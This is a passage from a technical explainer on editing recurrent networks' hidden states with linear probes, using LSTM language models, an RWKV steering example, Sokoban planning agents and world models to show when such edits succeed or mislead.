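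| After the edit | (0.985, 0.985) | 0 |
| One step later | (1.03, 0.985) | 0.45 |
| Two steps later | (1.06, 1.03) | 0.30 |

The edit's side effect on the stored position has become an error in the velocity, opposite in direction to the intended change. One step later, new observations have overwritten the whole edit.

In a linear recurrence with matrix A, an edit δ becomes A^k δ after k steps. Here A² = 0, so every edit disappears within two steps. An LSTM cell whose forget gate stays at 0.95 keeps 95% of an edit at each step, so about half remains after 13 or 14 steps. For small edits to a nonlinear network, the product of the derivatives ∂h_{t+1}/∂h_t replaces A^k. Training uses the same derivatives to propagate errors backwards.

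An edit that vanishes within two steps of real driving can last much longer when no new observations arrive. Suppose a world model uses this hidden state and predicts that the agent will move as far in the next step as in the last one. From the edited state (0.985, 0.985), its imagined rollout stays at 0.985 metres indefinitely, while the unedited rollout continues to 1.03, 1.06 and so on.

Paulo and colleagues asked RWKV, a recurrent language model, for a story about dogs. Just before it began its answer, they added a vector to its recurrent state once, and the story came out in French. They had computed the vector from the difference between the states for a prompt to use French and a prompt to write in English. The model's own output probably helped keep the story in French, since each French word it wrote became part of its next input. When they instead edited the activations that pass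 between layers, they had to repeat the edit at every word.

### Correcting a language model's grammar

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used probes for grammatical number to edit an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. An English verb has to agree with its subject even when other nouns come between them, so the model has to keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural across several words.

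They trained probes to predict the verb's number from the LSTM's activations. In sentences where the model went on to prefer the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, well before the verb was due. The researchers therefore made their edit there. After the LSTM had read the subject, they computed the probe's error against the correct number and moved the activations one step down the gradient of that error. For a logistic probe trained on log-probabilities, this amounts to

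h′ = h + η (y − p̂) w

where y is 1 for one number and 0 for the other, p̂ is the probe's probability and η is the step size, which they set to 0.5. Like the smallest edit, this one lies along w. Its size depends on how wrong the probe's answer was, and it doesn't aim for a particular reading. They edited the hidden and cell states of both layers and then let the model read the rest of the sentence.

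The edit raised the model's accuracy at choosing the correct verb form from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The first gain amounts to only three of 41 sentences, so the second, 18 of 369, is better evidence. The edit barely changed the model's predictions for other words. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", for example, the unedited model gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", while the edited model gave "suggests" a clearly higher one.

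The effect of the edit also persisted. Probes on later words remained more accurate than without the edit, and in some cases the gap grew. The improvement also spread to the LSTM's gates, which nobody had edited directly. This fits the view that the model carries the grammatical number forward and uses it at the verb. However, every edit pushed towards the correct answer. It would have been useful to compare these edits with ones towards the wrong number, which should have produced more errors, and with random edits of the same size, which should have had little effect.

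The same study found that probes trained on activations at the subject did poorly on later words, while probes trained on different words between the subject and the verb worked on one another's data. The LSTM evidently encodes number differently at the subject than it does afterwards, so an edit at a given time step needs a probe that works at that time step.

### Steering a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues edited the hidden state of a Sokoban agent trained only on reward to test whether it had learned to plan. The agent has three convolutional LSTM layers, which apply the same weights at every square of the board.

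They trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, and another to predict the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Both can also answer NEVER. On 1,000 test episodes, both did far better in every layer than probes on the raw board. Giving the probes the eight neighbouring squares as well hardly helped, so the information about a square is mostly stored at that square. A researcher can therefore read and edit the agent's intended route square by square.

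To make a square represent class k, they added the probe's weight vector for that class to the square's activations:

g′ = g + w_k

The researchers built 25 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and turned them into 200 by rotation and reflection. Without edits, the agent takes the short path. At every step, they added the NEVER vector to the hidden state at the squares of the short path, and they added a direction vector at the first square of the long path until the agent had stepped there. In another 200 levels, they did the same with vectors from the box probe to make the agent push a box along a longer route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. As a control, they repeated both experiments with random vectors of similar length.

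The table shows the success rates, averaged over five trained and five random probes.

| Edited layer | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, though their success rates had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. This is probably because some random vectors disrupt whatever the agent stores along the short path, leaving only the long one. Without this control, the 56% success rate for boxes in the first layer would look like much stronger evidence than it is.

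The effect on unedited squares is harder to explain as disruption. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, they added the direction vector to only one square of the long path, but the probes then decoded a connected route along that path. The agent had apparently made a new plan based on the edit.

Multiplying the vectors by too small a number had little effect, and too large a number pushed the activations far from anything the agent normally produces. Leaving out the NEVER vectors lowered the success rate, much more for the agent's own path than for the boxes. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent plans its own path mainly by ruling out squares.

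They also used edits to help the agent. In 200 further levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor. Pushing the box onto that target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent makes this mistake every time unless it first has to stand still for a few steps, which gives it time to compute. Adding vectors for the right plan let it solve such levels without the extra time. This is better evidence than making the agent take a detour, because a careless edit can easily make an agent play worse but is unlikely to make it solve a puzzle.

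### Changing any move in a hard level

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar agent and tried to change its next move at ordinary moments in difficult levels. They used the smallest edit with a floor. For a probe with weights p and a chosen level α,

h′ = h + max(0, α − p·h) p / ‖p‖²

The edit raises the score for the wanted direction to α unless the score is already higher. It also sets the scores of the competing directions to zero.

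Bush and colleagues add the same vector whatever the current reading is. This raises the score by ‖w_k‖², so the size of the change depends on the scale of the weights. In the two-unit network, adding w = (10, −10) to (1.00, 0.97) would give (11.00, −9.03), a velocity of 200.3 metres per second. Setting the final score to a chosen value avoids such jumps, although Taufeeque and colleagues still had to search for a good α. When α was too high, the agent moved at random.

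The researchers' probe for box directions had an F1 of 86.4%, and edits based on it changed the move as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were edits that directed the agent to push a box somewhere it could never be retrieved from, which the agent tended not to do. The researchers therefore also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked without making the level unsolvable, which happened in 82.5% of cases. This measure is more lenient because each case gets up to three attempts.

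The probe for the agent's own direction had an F1 of 72.3%, but its edits worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the lenient measure. A probe for which box the agent would move next had a slightly higher F1, 74.2%, but its edits worked in only 5.5% of cases, so F1 was a poor guide to whether an edit would work.

The 7.1% is far below the success rates above 90% that Bush and colleagues got for the agent's path, but the two experiments tested different interventions. Bush and colleagues edited the entire short path at every step, in simple levels where an alternative path was readily available. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square at arbitrary moments, leaving the old plan in place on the rest of the board. When they stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed it.

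### From probes to circuits

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) directly examined the same agent's hidden units. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one activation per square. They inspected all 96 channels and found 20 that mark where boxes will be pushed, each for one direction, and 10 that do the same for the agent's steps. Another 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. One can now read the plan without a probe by looking up the activation of the right channel at the right square.

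They then edited the channels and measured success in the lenient way.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Next action, copied to every square | 99.7% |

Their explanation is that a probe puts weight on any channel that helps it predict, including channels that merely correlate with the plan. An edit along the probe's weights therefore also changes units that don't matter. The difference is large for the agent's steps. For boxes it is less than four percentage points, with an uncertainty of more than two points on each figure, so the probe's weights already captured most of what mattered there.

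The agent channels scored lower than the box channels because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included many moments when it was pushing one. This also helps explain the 7.1% in the earlier paper.

The highest scores in the table are the least informative about planning, because they come from channels that hold the action the agent is about to take. The output layers read the action from these channels, so overwriting the channels is close to overwriting the action itself. In general, edits nearer the output work more reliably but reveal less about how the network reached its decision.

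Circuit analysis also examines the weights between channels, which explain how the plan forms. When a level begins, weights from the image activate path channels next to boxes and targets. Recurrent weights then extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Walls produce negative activations, which travel back along a path and erase it. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

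This account predicts the results of edits that researchers wouldn't think to try from probe results alone. The researchers started the agent with two unfinished routes in its hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each ending 2 squares short of the target. The agent chose the longer route, but it chose the shorter one when the longer route ended 3 squares short instead of 2. The agent therefore takes whichever route connects strongly first, rather than comparing lengths. In normal play, that is usually the shorter route.

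Changing the weights confirmed another prediction. On boards larger than those it trained on, the agent's paths faded before they reached their targets, and it failed zigzag levels more than 15 squares wide. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide.

The analysis also shows overwriting. When the agent moves, the new image sends a signal of opposite sign to the path channels at its new position, which deletes the move the agent has just made. If the plan uses the same square twice, separate long-term channels store the later move and pass it on once the earlier one is done. A stored move could also undo an edit to the short-term channels.

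Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and weights in four more agents trained from different random starts. They can't yet explain how the agent decides to switch from one box to another, and they studied only this architecture and this game.

### Removing the variable

Setting a variable to a new value tests whether behaviour follows it. Removing the variable tests how much the network needs it. For a linear probe, let v = w/‖w‖ be the direction of its weights with length 1, and subtract the part of h that lies along it:

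h′ = h − (h·v) v

The probe then outputs b for every hidden state. If b never occurs in practice, any drop in performance may come from the state being unusual rather than from the missing information. It is often safer to set the reading to its average or to its value in another real hidden state.

A recurrent network can recompute a variable after it has been removed from the hidden state. In the two-unit network, removing velocity after every step causes larger errors than the single removal described above. At a steady 0.3 metres per second, the velocity readings just before each removal after the first are 0.45, 0.525 and 0.5625, and they approach 0.6. Each removal leaves the stored position further behind the true one, so the next observation looks like a larger jump. A layer that reads the state before the removal would eventually get nearly twice the true velocity.

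In the path-channel study, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory in chosen channels by setting their previous values to zero at each step, then letting the network recompute them from the current image and the remaining channels. Erasing the 59 path channels this way cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because erasing more channels generally does more harm, they also tested random sets of 37 path channels, which cut it by 41.3%. The agent therefore depends far more on information stored in the path channels than on information stored in the others.

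A removal test should measure the network's behaviour, and a recent experiment on a world model illustrates why. In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) trained a small DreamerV3 model on three control tasks and fitted a linear probe on h_t to detect whether the model's latest prediction had been unusually inaccurate. The probe's output mostly tracked how many recent predictions had gone badly, which Aadithiyan calls confusion. On the cart-and-pole task, removing the probe's direction lowered the probe's score by 0.586, far more than removing any of 50 random directions did.

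Deleting the direction that a probe reads is bound to change the probe's score, while deleting a random direction in a 256-dimensional space should hardly change it, because the two directions barely overlap. More interestingly, the effect on later scores faded gradually, which means that the recurrence carries the direction forward. The model's next-step prediction error did not clearly change in any of five training runs. The experiment shows that the network keeps a record of its recent errors, but gives little reason to think that its predictions depend on that record.

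### Why an edit can fail

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a case where linear edits fail completely on information the network must be using. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. This requires storing every symbol, and even GRUs with 48 units repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly.

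The researchers looked for a separate linear part of the hidden state for each position in the sequence. To test a candidate, they replaced that part with the corresponding part from another sequence and checked whether the GRU repeated the first sequence with the right symbols exchanged. This worked every time in networks with 1,024 units and never in those with 48.

The small networks distinguished the positions by scale, much as a decimal number does with its digits. No part of the number 0.37 contains only the 7, so changing the 7 to a 2 means subtracting 0.05 from the whole number. Csordás and colleagues learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position, then subtracted the old symbol's vector at the right scale and added the new one's. This edit succeeded 83% of the time in the 48-unit networks. Someone who had tried only linear edits might have concluded that the network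 didn't use its memory of the symbols.

A linear edit can also fail because the network holds a second copy of the variable. This is likely in LSTMs, which carry two vectors from step to step, so it makes sense to edit both, as Giulianelli and colleagues did. In the Sokoban agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, replacing the cell state carried over from the previous step with its average lowered the solve rate by 21%, while doing the same to the hidden state left the agent unable to solve any level. Editing only the cell state would have missed most of the information that agent carried between steps.

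The effect of an edit also depends on the layer and the situation. Bush and colleagues found that box edits in the second layer usually worked in the levels with a long and a short route. In the corridor levels, box edits in that layer did no better than random vectors, although edits to the agent's path worked very well. An edit can also have no visible effect because the behaviour it would cause is already happening. If a robot is already braking for a red light, for example, making its hidden state encode a nearby person won't increase the braking.

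A failed edit becomes informative when the same method succeeds on another variable in the same network, or when edits of several strengths, at several layers and time steps, all fail. Even then, the failure makes it less likely that the network uses the variable but does not rule it out.

### Why an edit can succeed for the wrong reason

Large changes to a hidden state usually affect the network's output, so an effect alone is weak evidence that the network uses the variable. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probes the non-recurrent world models IRIS and DIAMOND. It reports that larger shifts along a probe's direction changed IRIS's predictions more, but shifts in random directions might have had the same effect. The output should also change in the way the variable implies. For example, increasing the encoded speed should make a robot brake earlier without changing its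 choice of route.

An edit can produce the expected behaviour through units that the network never uses for the variable. Suppose one hidden unit holds the robot's speed but connects to nothing, and another unit is always zero but would apply the brakes if it became active. A probe with weights (1, 1) reads the speed perfectly. An unpenalised probe can end up with such weights because gradient descent never changes its random starting weight on a unit that is always zero. To raise the reading from 0.3 to 1.3, the smallest edit adds 0.5 to both units, and the robot brakes because the second unit is now active. The unit that holds the speed has no effect on anything, so the braking doesn't show that the network uses its encoded speed.

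Aadithiyan mentions this danger and, as a check, takes the new value along the probe's direction from another real hidden state. That keeps the probe's reading realistic, but the edit still moves the hidden state along w and would still activate the brake unit. Copying the whole hidden state from a moment when the robot really was faster would not activate the brake unit, but would also change every other variable.

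A successful edit doesn't show that the researcher has named the variable correctly either. The faulty speed probe from earlier, with weights of about (0.263, 0.250), was fitted to data in which velocity was always half the position. At 1 metre, the hidden state is (1.00, 0.95) and the probe correctly reads 0.5 metres per second. The smallest edit that raises the reading to 1.0 gives (2.00, 1.90), which is the state of an agent 2 metres along and moving at 1 metre per second. A controller that brakes whenever the agent is more than 1.5 metres along, at any speed, will brake after this edit, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it brakes because it encodes a high speed.

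Editing position and velocity separately can distinguish the two explanations. Holding the position at 1.00 and raising the velocity to 1.0 gives the hidden state (1.00, 0.90), and this controller doesn't brake. It does brake when the velocity is held at 0.5 and the position is moved to 2.00, which gives (2.00, 1.95). These edits require a correct probe for each variable.
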